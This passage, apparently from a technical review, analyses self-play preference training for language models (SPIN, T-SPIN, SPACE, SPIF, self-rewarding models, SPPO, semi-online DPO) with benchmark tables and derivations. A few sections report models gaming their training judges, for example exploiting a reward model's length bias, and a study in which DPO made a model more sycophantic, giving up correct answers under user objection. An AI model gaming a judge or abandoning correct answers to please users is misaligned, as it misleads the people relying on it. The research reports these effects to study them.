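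One more epoch of SFT on the full dataset lowered the average to 57.23, so the gain did not come merely from seeing the data again. DPO, starting from the same model and using about 62,000 preference pairs ranked by GPT-4, reached 61.31. SPIN passed that score in its second round without preference labels. The leaderboard barely measures chat ability, though, which DPO's preference data were meant to improve. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, SPIN raised the score from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

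Two tests account for 78% of the total gain on the leaderboard. The score on GSM8K rose from 26.8 to 39.0, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 43.7 to 54.9. Scores on MMLU and Winogrande, which test general knowledge and everyday reasoning, ended slightly lower than they began.

Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth in the third round and raised beta fifty-fold in the fourth. At that beta, a pair loses most of its weight once its gap has grown by half a nat. Both changes would have slowed the model's progress even if it was still far from the dataset's distribution, so the plateau can't be attributed to convergence alone.

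They also tested whether a longer first round could match the second. Most of the gain came in the first two epochs, and further epochs never raised the scores to the second round's level. A new round therefore adds something that longer training does not, but it changes both the rejected responses and the reference policy, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

### Repeat runs and newer models

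Wang and colleagues ran SPIN on Zephyr-7B for five rounds as a baseline for their own method. Over the first three rounds, the average on the six original tests rose from 57.4 to 59.2, 60.5 and then 61.2, a gain of 3.8 points compared with 4.8 in the original run. It then fell to 60.6 and 60.2. If this run kept beta at 0.1 throughout, the much higher beta in the original run's fourth round could explain why that run levelled off while this one declined.

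SPIN did little for the Mistral-7B base model, which had not been through SFT. Wang and colleagues found that its average score on ten tests went from 48.4 to 48.6 over five rounds, with a peak of 49.3. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which has the same lead author, reports a change from 42.5 to 42.3 on a slightly different set of ten tests.

Li and colleagues tested SPIN on more recent models, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples. These are the averages over their four main tests:

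| Model | Before | SFT | SPIN, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-following version | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

Even after three rounds of sampling and training, SPIN ended within 0.2 points of SFT on every model. It did better on GSM8K, scoring 86.3 against SFT's 85.7 with Qwen3-4B and 39.1 against 36.9 with Mistral. Li and colleagues seem to have used SPIN instead of SFT, while Chen and colleagues applied it after SFT, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues' results do suggest that a developer with a modern model and an old dataset has little to gain from SPIN.

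Very large margins could explain the drop in SPIN's gradient norm that Li and colleagues saw, from about 10,000 to 0.0001. For the pairs' weight alone to explain the drop, it would have to fall from 0.5 to about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which happens at a margin of 19. With beta at 0.1, this is a log-ratio gap of 191 nats, or about 0.4 nats per token for two responses of 256 tokens, the length setting they used for sampling. The model could plausibly have moved that far, and may have learned to distinguish its old responses from the dataset's almost perfectly.

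### Does the signal vanish near the target?

The papers on T-SPIN and SPACE attribute SPIN's late decline to the opposite problem, in which the two responses become so similar that any policy minimises the loss. As the earlier analysis of SPIN's stopping point showed, this happens when the two texts are identical, but not when only their distributions are equal. The confusion may come partly from the formula that Wang and colleagues give for SPIN, which subtracts one logistic loss from another. A loss of that form would be zero for every policy once the distributions matched. SPIN's actual loss applies the logistic function to the difference between the two rewards, and it rises if the policy moves away from the target.

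A weaker, statistical version of the argument holds, because the labels become almost random as the policy nears the target. In the earlier example, the dataset gives response A 60% of the time and response B 40%. If the policy gives A 50% of the time, A is the chosen response in 60% of the pairs that contain both. About 100 such pairs are enough to distinguish this from an even split by two standard errors. Once the policy gives A 59% of the time, A is chosen in only 51% of these pairs, and the same test needs about 9,300 of them.

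There is little evidence that SPIN has come this close to its target in practice. If it had, the typical pair would keep a weight near 0.5, and the gradients would be noisy but not tiny. Li and colleagues instead measured a gradient collapse, which suggests that the pairs were too easy to tell apart. Their result may not apply to the later rounds in which other runs declined.

### Higher reward, lower probability

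*Triplets Better Than Pairs* identifies a second fault, which is that any reference policy can cause a mismatch between reward and probability. In nearly half of the training examples in the second round on Zephyr-7B, the dataset response had a higher reward than the model's own response but a lower probability.

In SPIN, this is roughly what success would look like, though it would be a reason for concern with human preference labels. If the policy matched the dataset exactly, both responses in a pair would come from the same distribution, and the dataset response would be less likely in about half of the pairs. The average log-probabilities are more informative because they should be equal at the target. Under SPIN, the dataset responses had the higher average in the first round and the lower one in the next two. Under T-SPIN, they had the higher average in all three rounds, which also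 departs from the target.

Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem in SPIN's first round. The dataset responses became less likely than under the reference policy, and the margin grew only because the probability of the model's own responses fell faster. The previous section showed that when the average log-probability of fresh dataset responses falls, the policy is moving away from the dataset in KL divergence. A fall is even more surprising here because the model was trained on these responses. Yet the average benchmark score rose in the same round for both models they tested. SPIN's early gains may therefore come partly from making the model's own bad responses less likely, rather than from closer imitation of the dataset.

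### T-SPIN: adding the first model's responses

T-SPIN trains on three responses to each prompt: the dataset response $y$, the previous policy's response $y'$ and a response $y_0$ from the model before any self-play. It ranks them in that order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + w \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

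Beta is 1 by default and multiplies the log-probabilities directly, since there is no reference policy. The weight $w$ of the second comparison is 0.1, or zero in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model. The second comparison is meant to keep providing a training signal if $y'$ becomes indistinguishable from $y$, because $y'$ should still be better than $y_0$.

Over five rounds, T-SPIN raised Zephyr-7B's average on ten tests from 38.6 to 43.5, while SPIN reached 40.6. The model scored 42.0 after SFT on all 200,000 dialogues, four times as many as T-SPIN used. With Mistral-7B, the final scores were 45.0 for T-SPIN, 42.3 for SPIN and 44.2 for SFT.

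GSM8K and IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as "write in more than 400 words", account for 88% of Zephyr's gain. The model began with only 2.8% on IFEval, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in a suitable format. An ablation without the second comparison scored 41.8 in the final round, so dropping the reference accounts for about 1.2 points of T-SPIN's lead over SPIN in that round, and the older responses account for about 1.7.

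The loss has a theoretical weakness that the benchmark scores do not show. The same use of Bayes' rule that gave SPIN's exact solution gives, for the first comparison alone,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

SPIN's solution has an additional factor of $\pi_t$, which comes from the reference policy. Without this factor, training moves a policy away from the dataset even when the two already match. For such a policy, the ratio is 1 for every response, so the loss is lowest when all possible texts, including gibberish, are equally likely. At a weight of 0.1, the second comparison barely changes this. In practice, training starts from a working model and makes small changes, so it stays far from this solution, much as SimPO does without a reference. But T-SPIN depends on the changes staying small, and longer training could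 be harmful.

### SPACE: judging each response separately

SPACE, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses noise-contrastive estimation. This technique learns an unknown distribution by training a classifier to separate real samples from artificial ones whose distribution is known. Here the previous policy supplies the artificial samples. With equal numbers of both, and with $h$ as the log-ratio relative to the previous policy, the loss is

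$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h(y)) + \log \sigma(-h(y'))\big]$$

SPIN can lower its loss while both responses become less likely, but SPACE penalises a fall in the dataset response's likelihood. Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the dataset response and −3 for the generated one. The gap is 5 nats and the SPACE loss is 0.18. If the log-ratios are −4 and −9, the gap is still 5 nats, so SPIN's loss is unchanged, but the SPACE loss rises to 4.02. In the experiments, dataset responses became more likely in SPACE's first round, and their log-ratios stayed near zero in the next two.

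If $y$ and $y'$ are identical, the loss is lowest when $h$ is zero, so such pairs hold the policy in place instead of having no effect. Wang and colleagues also prove that the policy that exactly minimises the loss matches the dataset's distribution, whatever the previous policy was, and that a policy which has reached this distribution will stay there. SPIN has both properties too when beta is 1, which makes them less of an advantage for SPACE. SPACE has no adjustable beta and in effect fixes it at 1. If the SPIN baseline used the standard value of 0.1, the two methods differed in beta as well as in the form of the loss.

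SPACE can also stop well short of its minimum. The gradient weight of a dataset response falls from 0.5 to 0.1 by the time its log-ratio reaches 2.2 nats, but matching the dataset may require a change of tens of nats for a long response.

After five rounds, SPACE had raised Mistral-7B's average from 48.4 to 52.4 and Zephyr-7B's from 44.9 to 49.0. SPIN's best averages were 49.3 for Mistral-7B and 48.3 for Zephyr-7B. Wang and colleagues also built self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, which did no better than SPIN overall. IPO has a finite target for the gap, so limiting the gap does not seem to be enough to improve on SPIN.

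Sampling three responses per prompt instead of one raised SPACE's first-round score on Mistral from 50.2 to 51.3. By the third round both versions scored 51.8, but the three-response version took 11.3 hours per round instead of 4.0.

### SPIF: a squared loss with limited rewards

SPIF, from Li and colleagues, gives each type of response a fixed reward to aim for:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIF}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta h(y) - \tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta h(y') + \tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h^2\big]$$

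The last average covers both types of response. With $c$ at 2, the target rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. If a reward overshoots its target, the gradient pushes it back, whereas SPIN's gradient only shrinks. The gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100 during training. Setting $c$ to 0.5 or 8 gave lower scores.

The reward limits alone don't keep the policy close to its predecessor. Beta is only 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 requires a log-ratio of 500 nats. The last term, with $\zeta$ also at 0.001, is a much tighter restriction. Minimising the whole loss for each response, and ignoring a small correction that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives

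$$h(y) \approx \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) - \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) + \pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

Exact training would therefore change a response's log-probability by at most about 1 nat per round. Close to the target, it would cover about half the remaining distance each time, like SPIN with a beta of 2. In the two-response example, where the target for A is 60% and the policy starts at 50%, the methods would give these results:

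| Method | Probability of A after round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN, beta 0.1 | 98% | almost 0% |
| SPIN, beta 1 | 60% | 60% |
| T-SPIN | 60% | 51% |
| SPACE | 60% | 60% |
| SPIF | 55% | 58% |

In practice, training stops far from the exact optimum. When Li and colleagues removed SPIF's last term, Qwen3-4B's four test scores fell by only 0.04 to 1.87 points. The term changes the ideal log-ratio from 500 nats to 1, so with such a small effect, training without it presumably stops long before the log-ratio reaches 500.

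### Are the gains larger than the noise?

A developer can keep the model from SPIN's best round, so the fairest comparison is between that round and a repair's final model:

| Repair | Model | Number of tests | Lead over SPIN's best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN | Zephyr-7B | 10 | 2.3 |
| T-SPIN | Mistral-7B | 10 | 2.4 |
| SPACE | Zephyr-7B | 10 | 0.8 |
| SPACE | Mistral-7B | 10 | 3.1 |
| SPIF | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 1.9 |
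| SPIF | Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.1 |
| SPIF | Qwen3-14B | 4 | 0.6 |

Some noise comes from the limited number of test questions. GSM8K has roughly 1,000 test problems, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. IFEval has 500 prompts, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Averaging ten tests would reduce the error to about 0.5 points if each test had an independent error of 1.5 points.

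Scores also vary between training runs. The T-SPIN and SPACE papers both report SPIN results for Zephyr-7B, and their third-round scores are identical on all eight shared tests, so they probably describe the same model. Two rounds later, one paper reports 22.9% on IFEval and the other 11.8%, and their averages over the eight tests differ by 1.0 points. In the SPACE experiments, Mistral's SPIN average fell by 0.7 points, then rose by 1.5 from one round to the next.

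By this standard, T-SPIN's leads and SPACE's lead on Mistral are probably real, while SPACE's lead on Zephyr could be chance. SPIF's lead on Qwen3-4B is fairly convincing because its results are averages over five random seeds. However, Li and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between seeds, and SPIF's lead on the 14-billion-parameter model is small.

Li and colleagues also tested SPACE independently. After three rounds, SPACE led SPIN by 0.9 points on Qwen3-4B and by 0.3 on both Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues had found a lead of 1.1 points with their version of Mistral on the same four tests after the same number of rounds.

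None of the three papers compares T-SPIN directly with SPACE. On the eight shared tests, their final Mistral models score almost the same, at 51.0 and 50.8. With Zephyr, T-SPIN leads by 1.8 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from IFEval, but the two SPIN runs also differed by 11 points on that test.

Tuning could matter as much as the choice of loss. Li and colleagues ran SPIN with its recommended settings, which Chen and colleagues had chosen for a different model. ORPO's apparent lead over DPO disappeared when other researchers lowered DPO's beta, and tuning SPIN's beta and learning rate might shrink the leads over SPIN too.

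## What changes when both responses are the model's own and a judge ranks them?

SPIN always marks the dataset response as chosen, so at best it reproduces the dataset. Iterative DPO removes that limit by letting the current model write both responses and having a judge choose between them. A round usually goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model, with the policy itself or with an answer checker.
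3. Pair a high-scoring response, as chosen, with a low-scoring one, as rejected. Skip the prompt if all the scores are equal.
4. Minimise the DPO loss on the pairs and start again with the new policy.

This loop has no target text, so the policy can keep improving as long as the judge can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

### What beta means with a judge

In SPIN, the reward is a log-ratio between two distributions, so 1/beta is a step size towards the dataset. A judge's reward is not tied to probabilities in this way, so beta is again the weight on the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a checker gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective solves it 40% of the time if beta is 1, 65% if beta is 0.5 and 99.98% if beta is 0.1.

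DPO would find these policies only if the labels reflected the size of the reward gap, and ordinary labels don't. A checker gives the same verdict every time, and a reward model always ranks the same response first, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. Because the labels are deterministic, beta no longer sets a finite target for the log-ratio gap.

If the judge reports a probability $p$ that the first response is better, the loss can use it directly. With $m$ as the margin,

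$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,p\,\log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-m)$$

The ideal gap is then finite, as if a share $p$ of human raters had preferred the first response, so beta sets the trade-off again. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives some evidence that using the judge's confidence helps. Llama 3 8B models learned to argue a case before a judge. Two versions trained on transformed values of the judge's confidence won 71% and 67% of contests against a model trained with ordinary DPO. A third version, which used the confidence itself, narrowly beat both.

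### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to write responses and judge them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of 5. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times. They paired the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, then trained the current model on these pairs using DPO with a beta of 0.1 to produce the next model.

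| Round | Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average length in characters | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | DPO, 3,964 pairs | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | DPO, 6,942 pairs | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

These win rates are not adjusted for length, and the answers became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the gain. Improvement was also uneven. On MT-Bench, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

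The last column shows how often the model ordered two responses as human raters did. This agreement rose by three points over two rounds of DPO, although the pairs contained no examples of judging. The 1,630 scoring examples had raised it much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the scoring instructions mattered even more, since with another rubric the model without those examples reached only 26.6% agreement instead of 65.1%.

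A simplified case in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows what happens if the judge knows nothing that the writer doesn't. The reward is the response's log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference. Putting both into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose the judge scores each answer by its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. If the policy gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%, a round of training with beta at 1 raises the first to 69%, and a round with beta at 0.1 raises it to 99%. This helps only if the answer the policy already makes more likely is usually the better one. A judge with a rubric may do better, because a model can sometimes detect a flaw in an answer that it was likely to write.

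*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics. It proposes having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

### Checking answers instead of judging them

Pang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing final answers with known solutions. The previous round's model served as the reference policy, and they chose a beta of 0.1 after trying values from 0.05 to 1. Their loss also included the likelihood term for the chosen response. Accuracy on three tests developed as follows, starting from Llama 2 70B Chat:

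| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | |
| MATH, competition problems | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | |

One experiment compared running a second round with adding more data to the first. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round reached 78.0%. The second round used fresh responses, but it also changed the reference policy and added training steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh responses.

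The gains shrink partly because there are fewer pairs to train on. Each pair needs a wrong answer, and a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 30 sampled solutions right about a fifth of the time. At 99%, this happens about three quarters of the time. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. Pang and colleagues made sampling more random in later rounds to produce more mistakes. SPIN has a similar difficulty as the model nears its target, but with judge-ranked pairs a developer can restore the training signal by adding harder problems.

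### SPPO and preferences that form a cycle

These methods all assume that responses have scores. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its method, SPPO, treats training as a game in which two policies each produce a response and a judge picks the winner. The goal is the game's Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

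Take three responses in a cycle, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, but each response still has a win rate against the current policy. If the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a draw counts as half a win, their win rates are 55%, 35% and 60%. SPPO uses the win rate, $W_t(y)$, as the reward for the round:

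$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(W_t(y)/\beta\big)$$

With beta at 1, one round changes the probabilities to about 52%, 26% and 22%. At the equilibrium, all three responses are equally likely, so every win rate is 50% and the policy doesn't change.

The update contains a partition function, which DPO would cancel. SPPO replaces its logarithm with the constant $1/(2\beta)$, which is exact when every response wins half the time, and fits each log-ratio $h_\theta$ separately:

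$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(h_\theta(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(W_t(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

Because the log-ratio is relative to the previous policy, a response that wins more than half the time should become more likely than before, whereas the DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. If the judge is certain about a single pair, SPPO's target rewards are +0.5 and −0.5, the same as SPIF's. Li and colleagues therefore place SPPO and SPIF in one family, though SPIF gets its labels from a dataset and SPPO from a judge.

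Wu and colleagues write $\eta$ for 1/beta and set it to 1,000, so beta is 0.001. A response with a win rate of 90% then has a target log-ratio of 400 nats, which training can't approach in one pass over 20,000 prompts. As with SPIN at a beta of 0.1, the formula for the exact solution is little help in predicting where the policy ends up. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover this setting, since it requires beta to grow with the square root of the number of rounds and applies to the average of the policies from all rounds.

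In the experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote five responses per prompt. PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters that compares two responses directly, picked the best and worst. Before training, the model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.1 and its answers averaged 1,676 characters.

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 2,189 |
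| IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 2,163 |

SPPO was the only method to improve in every round. However, Snorkel AI had already trained the same model with three rounds of DPO and the same judge, and its version scored 26.4. SPPO leads that version by about 2 points instead of 6, so most of its lead over DPO in the table may come from how well each method was tuned. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises SPPO for treating the judge's win probability as accurate, and adjusts it according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

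### How fresh do the responses have to be?

Iterative DPO usually generates responses for a whole dataset before training on them, but it can instead start generating with the latest model every few training steps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the synchronisation interval, $s$, which is the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO never updates the generating model, online DPO updates it at every step ($s = 1$), and semi-online DPO falls in between.

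They also ran Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method often used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to that difference.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a checker compared answers with known solutions, and each pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

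| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The last four rows are too close to rank, given standard errors of about 1.2 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23. Offline DPO is clearly behind on the first two tests. Updating the writer every 100 steps was enough to get the full benefit. This makes training more efficient, because many machines can generate the responses for those 100 steps in parallel.

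For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. Athene-RM-8B, a reward model, picked the best and worst responses. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores correct for length:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
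| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses helped even more here. Online DPO did better than GRPO in three columns and worse in the fourth. An interval of 100 steps was unstable with these settings, in which 32 steps covered every prompt once.

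### Beta and the reference policy in these runs

The two tasks used different settings:

| Task and method | Beta | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, offline DPO | 0.1 | Starting model |
| Mathematics, semi-online and online DPO | 0.1 | Updated together with the writer |
| Open-ended, all DPO runs | 0.01 | Starting model |
| GRPO, both tasks | 0.001 | Starting model |

The mathematics runs updated the reference policy whenever they updated the model generating the responses, so offline and online DPO differed in both the reference and the responses. The open-ended runs kept the reference fixed and still showed a large benefit, which is better evidence that the fresh responses themselves help.

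Online DPO with a moving reference is a special case. At every step, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The gradient of the DPO loss becomes

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Beta now only scales the step size, and nothing in the loss penalises the total distance from the starting model. With one correct and one incorrect response, the average reward in GRPO is one half, so GRPO raises the probability of the correct response and lowers that of the incorrect one, each with a weight of one half. Apart from GRPO's small KL penalty, its gradient is the one above without the factor of beta. GRPO used eight responses per prompt in these runs, but the similarity makes the close results on mathematics less surprising.

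When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference in online DPO on mathematics, the responses became very short and the reward on held-out problems fell. Shorter answers were more often correct early in training, so the preferred response in a pair initially tended to be the shorter one. Faster training also made the collapse more likely. These results suggest that beta and the reference policy do more than restrain the model, because fixing the reference should otherwise have made training safer.

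### Errors that the loss reinforces

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for quality. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of the score gap in each pair is error. Sampling more responses widens the gap without reducing that share.

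A consistent bias, such as one towards long answers, is worse. In the SPPO experiments, PairRM, the training judge, ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, while GPT-4 ranked SPPO higher by a wide margin. IPO's answers were the longest, and Wu and colleagues believe that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards length. A developer who checked progress only with PairRM would have picked the wrong model.

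Lanchantin and colleagues also saw responses grow longer under their reward model. They chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward, which limits the growth but leaves the length bias in the training pairs. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores also warrant some caution, because the online DPO model scored 83.1 with one judge and 62.8 with the other.

Training with a reward model can also weaken a skill that the prompts don't cover. After online DPO on the open-ended prompts alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematical and open-ended prompts together, with the checker for the former and the reward model for the latter, gave 57.3% on Math500 and slightly better chat scores than the open-ended prompts alone.

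If the policy improves but the judge never does, the policy may learn to exploit the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method meant to prevent this, called Meta-Rewarding. The model also grades its own judgements, and DPO trains it on pairs of good and bad ones. The method corrects separately for length. The same model still does the grading, so an error that affects both its answers and its judgements may survive.

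### Where developers use DPO now

In October 2026, *WildTrace* (2026) described SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of post-training, with DPO usually coming after SFT. Recent open models differ in who writes the pairs and where the DPO stage goes:

| Model | Order of stages | Writer of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, December 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Other models |
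| Ministral 3 Instruct, January 2026 | SFT, online DPO | The current policy |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning, January 2026 | SFT, GRPO, online DPO | The current policy |

*Ministral 3* (2026), from Mistral AI, gives the fullest account of online DPO in a released model. The policy writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses these probabilities instead of a hard label, and a rescaling makes it less sensitive to beta. A response that gets stuck in a loop automatically loses. For the reasoning models, the reward model receives only the final answer, without the reasoning. Mistral AI found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage for a model that also processes images, again with probabilities as labels.

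*Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO for a different purpose. It presents the contrast between a better and a worse response as a way to add capabilities that SFT alone can't provide. About half of the pairs take the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In most of the others, GPT-4.1 ranked responses from a pool of 23 models.

When preference labels depend on where each response came from, training can transfer other traits along with quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage, though the pairs contained no explicit examples of this behaviour. Training on only the Qwen pairs raised it to 35%, and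 swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

Under SPIN's reward formula, if one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward is the log-ratio of their distributions, which includes any difference in how readily they give in. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 trained models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the result. Pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the effect. When the current policy writes both responses, there is no difference between writers, so any remaining bias of this kind has to come from the judge.

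## Should the reference policy move forward after each round?

After each round, a developer can keep the first model as the reference policy, replace it with the latest policy (a reference reset), or use a mixture of the two. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move in total. Resets remove that limit, so both improvements and errors add up over the rounds. In SPIN, the choice also changes the final policy that exact training would produce.

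### How resets add up

Suppose the reward is the same in every round and training always finds the best policy for the KL-regularised objective. Real training does neither exactly, but the idealised case shows what a reset does to beta. With the previous policy as the reference, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them. After $T$ rounds from the first model, $\pi_0$, the result is

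$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference moves forward after each round, $T$ rounds give the same policy as a single round with a beta of $\beta/T$. For example, ten rounds at a beta of 1 give the same policy as one round at 0.1. Each round penalises only the distance from the previous policy, so the penalty on the total distance gets weaker each time the reference moves. If the first model stays as the reference, every round has the same solution, and beta still sets the strength of the penalty on distance from that model.

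A mixture falls in between. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the previous policy:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

Each round then keeps a share $\alpha$ of the log-probability changes made so far and adds $r/\beta$. The total approaches $r/\big(\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$, which is what a single round would produce with a beta of $\beta(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the effective beta never falls below a tenth of $\beta$.

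To see the difference, take two responses that start out equally likely, and suppose 55% of raters prefer A. With beta at 1, exact DPO training gives A these probabilities:

| Reference policy | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mixture, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 55% | 63% | 79% | 88% |
| Previous policy | 55% | 65% | 88% | 100% |

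With beta at 0.1 and the reference policy reset to the latest model after each round, the model's probability of giving response A would rise to 88%, 98% and 99.8% over the first three rounds, even though raters only slightly prefer A.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO's exact solution is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all the responses if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they do, fresh responses don't change the solution, so more rounds against a fixed reference would achieve nothing. In practice further rounds do help, as the open-ended experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues showed, because real training stops well short of the exact solution.

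Errors in the reward also accumulate when the reference policy is reset to the latest policy after each round. Over $T$ rounds, the effect of a judge's consistent bias grows in proportion to $T$, as do the true differences in quality, while the effect of errors that are independent between rounds grows only with the square root of $T$.

### A fixed reference changes where SPIN stops

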